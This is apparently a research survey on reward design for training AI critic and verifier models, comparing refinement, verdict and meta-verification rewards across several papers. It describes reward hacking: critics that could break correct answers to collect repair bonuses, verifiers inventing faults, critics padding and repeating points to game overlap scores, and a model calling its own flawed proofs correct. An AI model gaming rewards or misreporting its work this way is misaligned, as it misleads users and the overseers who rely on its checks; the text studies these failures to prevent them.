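In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, Tanveer (2026) had Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite attempt 100 olympiad problems, of which it solved 52. Three separate critics then judged the same solutions, and Gemini revised a solution only if a critic rejected it.

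| Critic | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected | Repaired | Broken | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same model | 41 of 48 | 18 of 52 | 9 | 3 | 58% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 27 of 48 | 1 of 52 | 12 | 0 | 64% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 of 48 | 0 of 52 | 0 | 0 | 52% |

The critic that caught the most errors did not help the most. It turned only three correct answers wrong, but this understates how often it misjudged them. It wrongly rejected 18 correct answers, and the reasoner kept 15 of them anyway. If the reasoner had replaced all 18 with wrong answers, accuracy would have been 43% (calculated). Tanveer counted unreadable reviews as acceptances, including 16% of gpt-oss-20b's reviews, so that critic may be less cautious than it looks. With only 100 problems, the difference between 58% and 64% could be chance.

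A reasoner that rarely revises its answers would distort training too, because the refinement reward doesn't discourage false rejections that the reasoner ignores. The critic could then learn to reject correct answers often, which would turn many more of them wrong when it is paired with a reasoner that follows its critiques.

People seem to revise better than language models. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) finds that people revise less often but that a much larger share of their revisions help, while the models' helpful and harmful revisions are about equally common. One remedy is to vote over many attempts. In *Refining Over Resampling*, Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) have a model criticise and revise eight solutions separately and then take the most common answer, so if one revision turns a correct answer wrong, the other attempts can outvote it. With Qwen2.5-1.5B this reached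 58.0% on MATH500, compared with 29.4% for a vote without revision. The critiques contributed little, since revision without them reached 55.6%, and the method used more computing power than the plain vote.

### How the reward sets the threshold for objecting

A critic can err by objecting too much or too little, and the reward affects which way it errs. Xi and colleagues compared three rewards in a preliminary experiment on GSM8K, using Qwen2.5-3B as the base for both models. They trained the reasoner to follow critiques faithfully and then froze it. The critic first learned to imitate critiques that had led to correct revisions. Reinforcement learning followed, with one of these rewards:

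| First answer → revised answer | Refinement reward | Difference reward | Correction bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong → correct | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Correct → correct | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Correct → wrong | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Wrong → wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The refinement and difference rewards both made the critic too conservative. Its critiques turned fewer correct answers wrong but got little better at fixing wrong ones. The correction bonus made the critic too aggressive, so its critiques fixed more wrong answers but still turned too many correct ones wrong. In every run, the critic got better at judging either correct or incorrect answers and worse at judging the other kind. Xi and colleagues suggest that this happened because all three rewards depend on the revision and not on the critic's verdict.

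It is no surprise that the refinement and difference rewards failed in the same way, since they give the critic the same average update.

A simple model accounts for the rest. Let $p$ be the probability that the first answer is correct, given everything the critic can tell from reading it. The critic can endorse the answer, which changes nothing, or challenge it. A challenge repairs a wrong answer with probability $\rho$ and breaks a correct one with probability $\kappa$. The critic earns more by challenging if

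$$\text{refinement: } (1-p)\,\rho>p\,\kappa,\qquad\text{correction bonus: } (1-p)\,\rho>0.2\,p\,\kappa$$

Under the bonus a repair earns 1.0 but a break forfeits only 0.2, so the critic can afford many more breaks. The table gives the probability of a correct answer below which it pays to challenge (calculated):

| A challenge repairs | A challenge breaks | Refinement reward | Correction bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
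| 30% | 30% | 50% | 83% |
| 10% | 30% | 25% | 63% |
| 30% | 10% | 75% | 94% |

Xi and colleagues' reasoner answered 66% of the GSM8K test problems correctly without a critic. For a critic that couldn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, each answer would have a 66% chance of being correct. With the rates in the first row, that critic would maximize the refinement reward by endorsing every answer and the bonus by challenging every answer. Challenging every answer would raise the average bonus from 0.13 to 0.19 but cut accuracy from 66% to 56%. Either habit would also improve the verdicts on one kind of answer, right or wrong, at the expense of the other, as in the experiment. The real critics were less extreme, and the actual repair and break probabilities may have differed.

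The conservative critic may be maximizing final accuracy. If a challenge repairs only 10% of wrong answers and breaks 30% of correct ones, accuracy is highest when the critic challenges an answer only if it is at least 75% likely to be wrong. The critic should therefore endorse an answer that is 70% likely to be wrong, even though this misleads anyone who reads the critique. Rarely challenging answers may also keep its repair rate low, because the critic gets little practice during training at writing challenges that work.

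Changing how readily a model flags errors is different from teaching it to detect them. *Inherited, Not Invented* (2026) measures the two separately, using words such as "Wait" that a model writes before revising its own work. After reinforcement learning, the model wrote "Wait" after 73.7% of passages with a planted error, up from 47.1%, and after 25.4% of error-free passages, up from 19.9%. A standard measure of how well all such markers separate the two kinds of passage rose from 0.57 to 1.09, so detection improved even though false alarms became more common. Training on outcomes can therefore teach a model to detect errors, though this model was judging its own reasoning, not another model's.

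The right threshold depends on how bad it is to break a correct answer. Zhang proposes valuing a repair at 1 and a break at $-\lambda$. Accuracy corresponds to $\lambda=1$, and the correction bonus to $\lambda=0.2$. If breaking a correct answer is twice as bad as leaving a wrong one, the 50% threshold in the table's first row falls to 33%. A system can also apply a threshold before it asks for a revision. Zhang trained classifiers to decide from the first answer alone whether to ask for one. For Qwen2.5-7B on BoolQ, revising everything lowered accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, while revising selectively raised it to 86.0%. For another model on causal inference, revising everything raised accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, but revising selectively left it at 56.1%. Zhang treats these results as exploratory because the records are insufficient to confirm that the test data were independent of the tuning.

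### Breaking an answer in order to repair it

With more than one round, the correction bonus could reward a break outright. Suppose the first answer is correct and the critic receives the sum of the rewards from two rounds (calculated):

| What happens over two rounds | Refinement reward | Difference reward | Correction bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer stays correct | 2 | 0 | 0.4 |
| The critic breaks it, then repairs it | 1 | 0 | 1.0 |

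This exploit is hypothetical, because Xi and colleagues trained on one round. It would also require the second round's reward to count towards the first critique. If each critique earned only its own round's bonus, breaking the answer would earn 0 and leaving it alone would earn 0.2. But if the rewards are added, a critic that can reliably break the answer gains by doing so whenever its chance of then repairing it exceeds 40%. The repair could be easy, since the critic only has to point back to the original answer.

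Researchers in reinforcement learning encountered this kind of problem long before language models. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm reported that their simulated bicycle rider circled the starting point because they had rewarded it for riding towards a goal but had not penalised it for riding away. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) describes this case and another in which a soccer robot, rewarded for touching the ball, learned to stand beside it and vibrate.

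Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards avoid such failures. Give every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and reward each move from $s$ to $s'$ with

$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor for later rewards. Adding $F$ to the original reward leaves the best policies unchanged. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other form of extra reward can change them, unless one assumes more about the task.

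*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of lecture slides, presents the proof. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the highest total reward available after taking action $a$ in state $s$. Adding $F$ changes it to $Q(s,a)-\Phi(s)$. Since $\Phi(s)$ is the same for every action in that state, the best action doesn't change. The baseline result for critiques holds for much the same reason.

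For a critic, let the potential be the oracle's score for the current answer, $R(y_t)$. Without discounting ($\gamma=1$), $F$ is then the difference reward, and over $T$ rounds all the intermediate scores cancel:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big[R(y_{t+1})-R(y_t)\big]=R(y_T)-R(y_0)$$

The critic cannot raise this total by breaking the answer and then repairing it. The correction bonus does reward that behavior, because it gives 1.0 for a path that ends where it began, and no potential can produce that reward.

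Giving the repair bonus only once per question would not fix this. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes that a one-time bonus prevents repeated collection but can still change which path is best. Here, breaking the answer once and then repairing it would still earn 1.0. The paper also warns that bonuses given at every step can make longer attempts more attractive. The 0.2 bonus for staying correct has this flaw if the critic can prolong the loop, since ten rounds of doing nothing would earn 2.0.

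With a discount factor of $\gamma=0.9$ in the formula, keeping a correct answer earns −0.1 per round, which looks like a penalty for doing the right thing. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that individual moves around a loop may well earn positive amounts. Only the discounted total is the same for every policy.

The theorem is about the best policy, which a model may not find. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) gives the example of an agent that must reach a goal without stepping into lava. Halfway there, the best step forward earns at most 0.12 in extra reward, while a step into the lava earns 0.5, because the potential is negative until the attempt ends and then becomes zero. The extra rewards add up to the same total over a whole attempt either way, but a learner that hasn't yet discovered this may favor the lava.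 Xi and colleagues' difference reward also had the right optimum, but training with it produced a critic that was too conservative.

### Faulty references and judges

All these calculations assume that the oracle is right. Suppose the answer key to the baker's problem gives 15 because whoever wrote it forgot the broken eggs. If the reasoner first correctly answers 13, a critique that leads it to ignore the broken eggs earns the full reward, including the correction bonus, for making a correct answer wrong.

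Wrong reference answers matter more as the reasoner improves. Suppose 2% of the reference answers are wrong and no wrong answer from the reasoner matches one of them. About 3% of the answers scored as wrong are then really correct for a reasoner with 60% accuracy, compared with about 28% for one with 95% accuracy (calculated). Many of these cases would only waste training, since every critique earns 0 if no revision reaches the mistaken reference. They do harm when the reference contains a common mistake that a critic can easily suggest. Faulty oracles are not rare in raw data. Xie and colleagues discarded 7,623 of 26,443 programming problems before training CTRL because of malformed tests and overlap with other data.

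A judge model can also approve a revision that makes a correct answer wrong. *Approval Integrity and Recovery in LLM Answer Publication* (2026) follows answers to reading questions through several revisions, with a checker model assessing each version. In one case, a revision changed the correct answer, Bernini, to Canova, and the checker approved the change. At that stage, among 65 answers the checker had approved at the start, it newly accepted four errors and seven corrections. The experiment doesn't test whether the checker favoured revised text because it was new.

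If a judge had that preference, RCO's critique utility could reward the critic even for challenges that often break correct answers. Leaving the answer alone earns 0.5. Suppose, using invented rates, that a challenge breaks the answer 30% of the time and otherwise leads to a correct answer in new words. If the judge prefers the new wording 70% of the time and the broken answer 20% of the time, the challenge earns 0.55 on average.

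## Rewarding the verdict and the reasons behind it

A critic has to judge whether an answer is correct, and it has to help the reasoner improve it. The refinement reward and its variants pay for the help, so they teach the critic to judge well only where better judgement changes the revised answer. But an oracle that can score the revised answer can also score the first one, and every critique already contains a verdict to compare with that score. Let $v(c)$ be 1 if critique $c$ calls the answer correct and 0 if it calls the answer incorrect. The verdict reward is

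$$r_{\text{verdict}}(x,y,c)=\begin{cases}1&\text{if } v(c)=R(y)\\0&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

A critique of the baker's wrong answer of 15 receives a reward of 1 if it calls the answer incorrect and 0 if it endorses it, regardless of what else the critique says.

This avoids several of the problems described earlier. The reward doesn't depend on the reasoner, so the reasoner's chance variation adds no noise, and training needs no revisions. Successes are also common, since even a critic that tosses a coin is right half the time. At that rate, fewer than 1% of groups of eight critiques would all get the same score (calculated).

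The verdict reward also removes a reason to endorse doubtful answers. The critic gets the most reward by calling an answer incorrect whenever it is more likely wrong than right, even if its objections rarely lead to a corrected answer. Under the refinement reward, a critic whose advice did more harm than good was better off endorsing such an answer.

### Paying each role for its own work

In *MarsRL*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2025) argue for rewarding a critic based on its verdict alone. One model plays all three roles in their system. The solver answers the question, the verifier (the critic) looks for errors, and the corrector revises the answer if the verifier reports any.

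Suppose the solver correctly answers 13, the verifier reports an error that isn't there, and the corrector answers 13 again. If all three roles share a reward for the final answer, the false alarm receives the full reward. It also gets a positive advantage if another attempt in its group ends in a wrong answer. Harmless false alarms may be common. In Tanveer's experiment, a shared reward would have rewarded 15 of the 18 false alarms that came from the reasoner's own model.

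MarsRL therefore rewards each role separately. The solver and the corrector each get a positive reward if their own answer matches the reference, and the verifier gets one if its verdict is right. Each question goes through at most five steps in training (solver, verifier, corrector, verifier, corrector). At each step the model generates groups of eight outputs from the same input, so the group-relative comparison is always between outputs for the same role and input.

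The headline result is a rise from 86.5% to 93.3% on AIME 2025, a set of hard competition problems. However, 86.5% is the accuracy of the untrained solver alone, while 93.3% is that of the whole trained system. The full results separate the two:

| What training used | AIME 2025, solver alone | AIME 2025, whole system | BeyondAIME, solver alone | BeyondAIME, whole system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 86.5% | 85.6% | 64.9% | 63.3% |
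| The solver's outputs only | 89.5% | 90.8% | 67.3% | 66.0% |
| The verifier's and corrector's outputs only | 90.4% | 91.7% | 69.0% | 71.1% |
| All outputs | 91.1% | 93.3% | 70.2% | 73.8% |

Before training, checking and correcting lowered the solver's score on AIME 2025 by 0.9 points. After training, they raised it by 2.2 points. On BeyondAIME, a harder set, they lowered the score by 1.6 points before training and raised it by 3.6 after. Most of the whole system's improvement came from a better solver. Oddly, the solver improved more when the model trained on the verifier's and corrector's outputs than when it trained on the solver's own. Liu and colleagues suggest that learning to check led the model to reason at greater length in every role. The solver's outputs grew from about 19,000 tokens to 28,000 when the model trained on the verifier's and corrector's outputs, and to 23,000 when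 it trained only on the solver's.

The trained verifier and corrector also helped fixed solvers they had not trained with. On AIME 2025, they raised the original solver's accuracy from 86.5% to 91.7%, and that of DeepSeek V3.1, a different model, from 86.2% to 91.2%. Liu and colleagues' argument against a shared reward is sound, but they report no run with one, and the verifier and corrector improved together. The results therefore don't show how much the separate rewards contributed.

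MarsRL compared three ways of picking answers for the verifier to judge, and the best one prioritized wrong answers. This improved error detection, which the corrector needs, but it could also shift the verifier's threshold, because the 50% threshold applies to the mix of answers seen in training. If wrong answers are three times as common relative to correct ones in training as in use, the verifier gets the most reward by rejecting answers that are up to 75% likely to be correct in use (calculated). The shift is hypothetical for MarsRL, but anyone who trains a critic on a selected mix of answers should measure its false alarms on an unselected one.

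*RL Tango (2025)* divides the work similarly. It trains a generator and a verifier in turn. The verifier judges the steps of a solution in words, and these judgements help train the generator but aren't given to it as advice.

The verdict reward is incomplete for a critic that is meant to advise, because "Incorrect" gets the same reward as "Incorrect: take away the 8 broken eggs first". MarsRL can partly make up for this by training the corrector to work with whatever reports it gets. A fixed reasoner can't be trained this way, so its critic has to supply the advice itself.

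### Verdicts first, then revisions

Xi and colleagues responded to their conservative and aggressive critics by training in two stages. In the first stage the critic judges each step of a solution and then the final answer, and earns the verdict reward. The second stage adds the refinement reward:

$$r=R(y')+0.2\;r_{\text{verdict}}(x,y,c)$$

It also penalizes the model for drifting from the critic that the first stage produced, so that the model doesn't lose its ability to judge as it learns to advise.

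The next table gives their results for Qwen2.5-3B on MATH and on AQuA, a set of multiple-choice problems. The CTRL row comes from their own run of CTRL, which uses only the refinement reward.

| Critic | MATH, after revision | MATH, right verdicts | AQuA, after revision | AQuA, right verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.9% | | 50.0% | |
| Imitation only | 44.2% | 66.5% | 46.5% | 62.0% |
| CTRL | 46.1% | 69.3% | 53.5% | 62.2% |
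| Critique-RL | 48.6% | 82.8% | 56.7% | 69.9% |
| First stage only | 45.9% | 78.7% | 54.7% | 68.2% |
| Second stage only | 47.6% | 79.7% | 53.9% | 66.5% |
| Second stage without the verdict reward or the drift penalty | 47.3% | 77.7% | 53.5% | 61.6% |
| Second stage with the difference reward | 48.2% | 82.6% | 53.9% | 68.4% |
| Second stage with the correction bonus | 47.7% | 82.0% | 54.7% | 68.4% |

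On MATH, 63.1% of the first answers were wrong, so a critic that rejected every answer would have given the correct verdict 63.1% of the time. CTRL's verdict accuracy of 69.3% is only a little better than that, and Critique-RL's 82.8% is far better.

Better verdicts alone did little to improve the reasoner's accuracy, since knowing that an answer is wrong doesn't fix it. The first-stage critic gave the right verdict on MATH 9.4 points more often than CTRL's critic, yet the reasoner was slightly less accurate with its critiques. Training with both rewards from the start gave an accuracy of 47.6%, and putting a verdict stage first added another point.

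Comparing the difference reward with the refinement reward shows how much of this could be chance. Both give the critic the same average update, so the two runs should have scored the same, but they differed by 0.4 points on MATH and 2.8 on AQuA. On AQuA, the other variants score 2.0 to 3.2 points below the full method, about the same as that chance gap, so the evidence for the second stage and for the order of the stages comes mainly from MATH. Xi and colleagues also report the best results from each stage's 500 training steps, which would inflate the scores if they chose those results by test score.

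On AQuA, 68.2% of the critic's verdicts were right after the first stage of training. A second stage that rewarded only revisions lowered this to 61.6%, below the level that imitation alone had reached. Rewarding only revisions can therefore weaken a skill the critic already has.

With the 7-billion-parameter model, Critique-RL reached 58.4% on MATH, compared with 53.9% for CTRL. Its verdicts were right 85.2% of the time, compared with 71.4% for CTRL's. On AQuA it led CTRL by only 0.8 points, or two questions. Xi and colleagues also tested the critics with an oracle that identified the wrong answers, so that only their advice could affect the results. Critique-RL's critic still did best, which suggests that learning to judge had also improved its advice.

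### Paying for advice only after a right rejection

*RefCritic* combines the two rewards differently. It pays for revisions only if the first answer was wrong and the critic said so. If $\bar R$ is the share of correct answers among several revisions, the reward is

$$r=r_{\text{verdict}}+\lambda\,\bar R\quad\text{if the critic rejects a wrong answer,}\qquad r=r_{\text{verdict}}\quad\text{otherwise}$$

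This closes MarsRL's loophole, since a false alarm earns nothing even if the reasoner ignores it. But it makes a successful rejection worth more than a successful endorsement. With $p$ and $\rho$ as before (the chance that the answer is correct and the chance that a rejection repairs a wrong one), endorsing earns $p$ on average, and rejecting earns $(1-p)(1+\lambda\rho)$, so the critic gains by rejecting if

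$$p<\frac{1+\lambda\rho}{2+\lambda\rho}$$

With equal weights ($\lambda=1$) and a 50% repair rate, the threshold is 1.5 ÷ 2.5, or 60%. The critic therefore gets more reward on average by rejecting an answer with a 55% chance of being correct, even though that answer is probably right.

Whether this is a fault depends on the break rate, which doesn't appear in the formula. The next table compares the thresholds under each reward with the one that maximises final accuracy. All the thresholds are calculated, assuming that an endorsed answer stays the same.

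| A rejection repairs | A rejection breaks | Verdict reward | RefCritic, equal weights | Critique-RL, second stage | Best for final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30% | 50% | 60% | 58% | 63% |
| 50% | 10% | 50% | 60% | 70% | 83% |
| 10% | 30% | 50% | 52% | 38% | 25% |

In the first row, RefCritic's bias towards rejection is almost exactly what accuracy requires. In the last row the bias is harmful, because rejections break more answers than they repair and RefCritic's reward has no extra penalty for breaking one. Critique-RL's reward includes breaks, so its threshold moves in the right direction in every row, though not far enough. Someone reading the verdicts would want the 50% threshold in all three cases. One verdict can't both serve accuracy and inform a reader in this way, but a critic could state its confidence and let each user apply their own threshold.

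RefCritic trains in stages too, partly to save computing power. Each answer gets eight critiques and each critique gets eight revisions, so the refinement reward requires 64 revisions per answer. The critic first trains for 600 steps on verdicts alone ($\lambda=0$) and then for 300 steps on both rewards ($\lambda=1$). The table shows the reasoner's accuracy after one round with each critic:

| Critic | Qwen2.5-14B, AIME 2025 | Qwen2.5-14B, Olympiad | R1-Distill-14B, AIME 2025 | R1-Distill-14B, AIME 2024 | R1-Distill-14B, Olympiad |
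|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.4% | 45.8% | 49.1% | 67.6% | 77.7% |
| Imitation only | 15.0% | 46.6% | 51.3% | 71.4% | 78.7% |
| After the verdict stage | 18.5% | 51.4% | 55.1% | 73.5% | 80.4% |
| After both stages | 21.2% | 55.7% | 56.3% | 72.8% | 80.3% |

Qwen2.5-14B gained 2.7 points on AIME 2025 in the last stage, partly because it trained for longer. A control that continued training on verdicts alone reached 19.6%, so the refinement reward accounts for about 1.6 points of the gain. On Olympiad problems it accounts for 2.1 points. For R1-Distill-14B, a model already trained to reason at length, the last stage added 1.2 points on one test and slightly lowered the results on the other two. Much of what a model learns from the refinement reward may be how to find the error, which a strong reasoning model can learn from verdicts.

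Good verdicts are also useful when the model doesn't revise its answers. When R1-Distill-14B answered each AIME 2025 problem 64 times, a plain vote was right 62.0% of the time. Voting only on the answers that RefCritic's critic accepted raised this to 68.1%.

### Right verdicts for wrong reasons

RefCritic's first experiment shows that a critic can judge answers accurately without giving useful critiques. A critic trained only by imitation judged 80.6% of Qwen2.5-14B's answers on AIME 2025 correctly, compared with 51.8% for the untrained model. Yet its critiques raised the reasoner's accuracy only from 14.4% to 15.0%. The researchers found that the critic often reached correct verdicts through flawed or superficial reasoning, and often located an error without saying how to fix it.

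The critic's 80.6% accuracy may also be less impressive than it looks. If it judged a typical sample of the reasoner's answers, 85.6% of them were wrong, so rejecting every answer would have been more accurate. Even on a balanced sample, many of its correct verdicts could be lucky guesses. A critic that knows the right verdict in some cases and tosses a coin in the rest should guess right as often as it guesses wrong. If it is wrong 19.4% of the time, it is also right by luck 19.4% of the time, which is about a quarter of its correct verdicts (calculated).

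Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, measured how often critics make the right choice but give flawed reasons. Their critics compare two answers to a prompt, criticise both and choose the better one. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was also one of the critics tested, then checked whether each critique made the same points as one written by a person. Flawed critiques accompanied 26% of the right choices by Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% of those by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% of those by a 7-billion-parameter critic trained on its choices alone. Some of these critiques were false and others were true but trivial. The true shares may be lower, because a sound critique can make different points from the person's.

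The same researchers found very few mathematical solutions that reached a right answer by invalid reasoning. They attribute the difference to the number of possible answers. It's hard to guess the right number, but a random guess between two answers is right half the time. A verdict on a single answer also has only two possible values, so the critics in this section can also be right by chance.

Training on verdicts can also improve the reasons, as it did in Fan and colleagues' experiment on mathematical solutions. RefCritic's critics never trained on labelled steps, but their scores for locating the first error on ProcessBench rose from 49.7 to 68.0 for Qwen2.5-14B and from 68.8 to 77.1 for R1-Distill-14B. Their critiques also became much longer, from about 500 tokens to 3,500 for Qwen2.5-14B. Critics have less need to check each step of an essay or a conversation, so the same gains may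 not appear there.

### A second model that checks the reported faults

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a verifier for mathematical proofs, where there is often no final answer to compare with a reference. Mathematicians scored a sample of proofs written by a language model. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a proof with minor errors or omissions got 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one got 0. The verifier lists the faults it finds and then gives a score $s'$. Its verdict reward depends on the distance from the mathematicians' score $s$:

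$$R_{\text{score}}=1-|s'-s|$$

Shao and colleagues saw that a verifier could earn all of this by giving a flawed proof the right score and inventing the faults. They therefore added what they call meta-verification. Mathematicians also scored the verifier's analyses, according to whether the reported faults exist and whether they justify the score. A second model, the meta-verifier, learned to predict these scores by reinforcement learning, and its score became a factor in the verifier's reward:

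$$R_V=R_{\text{format}}\cdot R_{\text{score}}\cdot R_{\text{meta}}$$

Because the parts multiply, a good score in one can't make up for a zero in another. Take a proof with a fatal error, so that $s=0$ (the meta-verifier's scores are invented):

| The verifier's analysis | $R_{\text{score}}$ | $R_{\text{meta}}$ | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the fatal error, scores the proof 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
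| Invents an error, scores the proof 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Names the fatal error but calls it minor, scores the proof 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Finds no error, scores the proof 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Without the meta-verifier, the invented error in the second row would earn the same reward as the real one in the first. The meta-verifier checks only the faults that the verifier reports. If a proof has two fatal errors, naming either one justifies a score of 0, and the reward gives the verifier no reason to look for the other.

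With the new reward, the average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96 on proofs set aside for validation, while the accuracy of the verifier's scores stayed the same. This confirms that accurate scores don't guarantee sound reasons. But the quality figures are the meta-verifier's own ratings, which the verifier was trained to raise. The verifier may now invent fewer faults, or it may have learned to invent faults that the meta-verifier accepts. Having mathematicians score the new analyses would distinguish between these explanations.

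Shao and colleagues use the same idea to train a model to assess its own proofs honestly. When they asked a model to write a proof and assess it in one go, it tended to call the proof correct even where the verifier easily found flaws. They then rewarded it with 0.76 times the proof's score plus 0.24 times a reward for the self-assessment, which uses the same score and meta-verification factors as above. A flawed proof that deserves 0 earns 0.24 if the self-assessment identifies and explains the flaw, and nothing if it claims success. A perfect proof earns 1.0 if the self-assessment scores it correctly and 0.76 if it wrongly gives a 0 (calculated), so a perfect proof always earns more than an admitted failure.

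People checked the checkers at first, but less and less as training went on. In the last two rounds, the models labelled new proofs without any human scores:

1. The verifier analyses each proof many times.
2. The meta-verifier examines every analysis that reports a fault, also several times, and a majority decides whether the fault is real.
3. If enough confirmed analyses agree on the lowest score given, the proof gets that score.
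4. If no analysis contains a confirmed fault, the proof gets a 1.
5. The remaining proofs are thrown out or go to human experts.

The argument for this is that checking a reported fault is easier than finding one, and that repeated attempts find faults that a single attempt misses. If each analysis had an independent 10% chance of noticing an error, 64 analyses would all miss it only about 0.1% of the time (calculated). But the analyses aren't independent, because they come from one model. If the verifier can't recognise a certain kind of error at all, the procedure labels every proof that contains it as perfect, and the next verifier trains on those labels.

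Shao and colleagues report good agreement between the automatic labels and expert judgement in quality checks. Mathematicians graded the competition results, which makes them a more public test. The final model searched for proofs that passed all 64 of its own checks, and it fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and 11 of the 12 from the 2024 Putnam competition. For the problems it did not fully solve, it usually identified the real faults in its proofs. Its favourable verdicts were therefore generally reliable on competition problems, where experts can still check them.

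### Comparing the reasons with a person's

A model may be a poor judge of reasons if it has nothing to compare them with. Wang and colleagues labelled 49 critiques by hand as sound or unsound and tested two ways of predicting the labels. One was to ask a model directly whether the critique was sound. The other was to give the model a person's critique of the same answers, have it pick out the main points of both critiques, and measure the overlap.

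| Model that checks the critique | Asked directly | Compares main points with a person's critique |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% | 92% |
| GPT-5 mini | 49% | 86% |
| GPT-4o mini | 27% | 73% |

When asked directly, GPT-4o mini gave answers that would have been more accurate if reversed. The sample is small, and none of these models was trained specifically for the task, as DeepSeek's meta-verifier was. Faults in a proof are also more clear-cut than faults in a conversation. Still, the results suggest that we shouldn't assume a capable model can check reasons well.

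Wang and colleagues therefore pay their critic for agreeing with people. The overlap $S$ between the critic's main points and the person's is an F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the critic's points that match the person's) and recall (the share of the person's points that the critic covers). The reward is

$$R=\begin{cases}-1&\text{if the format is invalid}\\0&\text{if the choice is wrong}\\1+\lambda\cdot\mathbb{1}[S>0.5]&\text{if the choice is right}\end{cases}$$

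They first rewarded recall alone, and the critic learned to pad its critiques with as many points as possible. Its reward rose while its benchmark results fell. For example, if the person made two points, a critic that lists ten, including both of those, has perfect recall but 20% precision and an F1 score of only 0.33.

F1 worked for longer, but late in training the critic began to repeat itself. Its critiques became far too long, and it chose the right answer less often even as the reward for reasons rose. Repetition could have raised that reward by increasing precision. Suppose a critique makes three points, and one of them matches one of the person's two points. Its F1 score is 0.4, too low for the bonus. If it makes the matching point five times and the scoring model counts each copy, precision rises to 5 out of 7 and F1 to 0.59, which earns the bonus (calculated). Wang and colleagues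 responded by telling the scoring model to check for repeated arguments first. Both of these failures occurred in real training runs, unlike most in this section.

Only 36,255 of the 164,062 training pairs came with human critiques. For the rest, a model called MetaRM predicts the reward for reasons from the critique's text. MetaRM had to keep learning alongside the critic, because a version trained only once started with about the same accuracy but became less accurate as the critic's writing changed. Giving the reward for reasons only on pairs with human critiques worked worse than not using it at all, which the researchers attribute to conflicting rewards.

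The paper reports that the 7-billion-parameter critic chose correctly 64.8% of the time on average over seven benchmarks, compared with 61.6% without the reward for reasons. However, the seven results for the full method average 63.4% (calculated), so the improvement is about 1.8 points, not 3.2. Wang and colleagues also tested whether the critiques were more useful. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much stronger model, critiques of the same pairs of answers and told it to write a new answer guided only by the critiques. Its accuracy was 68.4% on MATH500 and 87.2% on HumanEval+, a set of programming tasks, when the critic had been rewarded for its reasons. Its accuracy was 67.0% and 82.3% when the critic had been rewarded only for its choices.

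Here people check the critic only indirectly. A scoring model interprets the critiques they wrote, and for most of the pairs MetaRM predicts what they would have written. The reward is also limited by what people notice, because a critic that finds a real fault the person overlooked gets no credit for it and loses precision. This matters little for ordinary conversations but a great deal for work that people can't easily judge, where they would most like a critic's help.

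### Reasons that a formula can check

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OmniVerifier-M1*, do without a judge model by asking for reasons in a form that a formula can score. Their verifier decides whether an image fits a written prompt. If it doesn't, the verifier draws a box around the part that is wrong. The training data contain the right verdict and the right box $B^*$, and the reward for the reasons is the overlap between the two boxes:

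$$R_{\text{meta}}=\frac{|B\cap B^*|}{|B\cup B^*|}$$

They compared this with written explanations, which a small language model checked against a reference explanation. The table shows the accuracy of the verdicts on ViVerBench, a test of image verification:

| Starting model | Before training | Written explanations | Boxes | Boxes, rewarded separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OmniVerifier-7B | 65.0% | 66.2% | 66.1% | 66.8% |
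| Qwen3-VL-8B | 65.4% | 67.0% | 67.1% | 68.0% |

According to the paper's abstract, boxes outperform written explanations, but the scores are practically equal. Boxes do save time and memory. For the smaller model, a training step took about 8 minutes with boxes and 10 with explanations, because computing an overlap is about a thousand times faster than querying another model.

Zhang and colleagues also say that boxes inherently prevent the verifier from exploiting the reward. The verifier has no judge to persuade, and if it draws a box around the whole image, it earns only a fraction of the full reward, equal to the share of the image that the fault fills. But a box marks only the fault's location. If the prompt asks for five eggs in a bowl and the image shows six, a box around the eggs earns the full reward even if the verifier thinks their colour is wrong. The people or programs that drew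 the reference boxes also need checking, but someone can do that once, before training, rather than for every critique.

The last column of the table concerns how to combine the two rewards. In the other columns, as in DeepSeekMath-V2 and in Wang and colleagues' method, the reasons earn a reward only if the verdict is right. Zhang and colleagues argue that this wastes information, because the reasons can earn a reward only in the share of attempts, $p_{\text{acc}}$, where the verdict is right. They prove that the signal-to-noise ratio of the update for the reasons (its squared average divided by its variance) falls to at most $p_{\text{acc}}$ times what it would be without the condition. They therefore use every faulty image twice, once with a reward for the verdict and once with a reward for the box alone.

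A verdict with two possible values is seldom right much less than half the time, so $p_{\text{acc}}$ is seldom close to zero, where they describe the loss as severe. At the 65% accuracy of their starting models, the bound implies that training needs at least about 1.5 times as many attempts to learn the reasons equally well (calculated). The measured benefit of separate rewards is correspondingly small, at 0.7 and 0.9 points.

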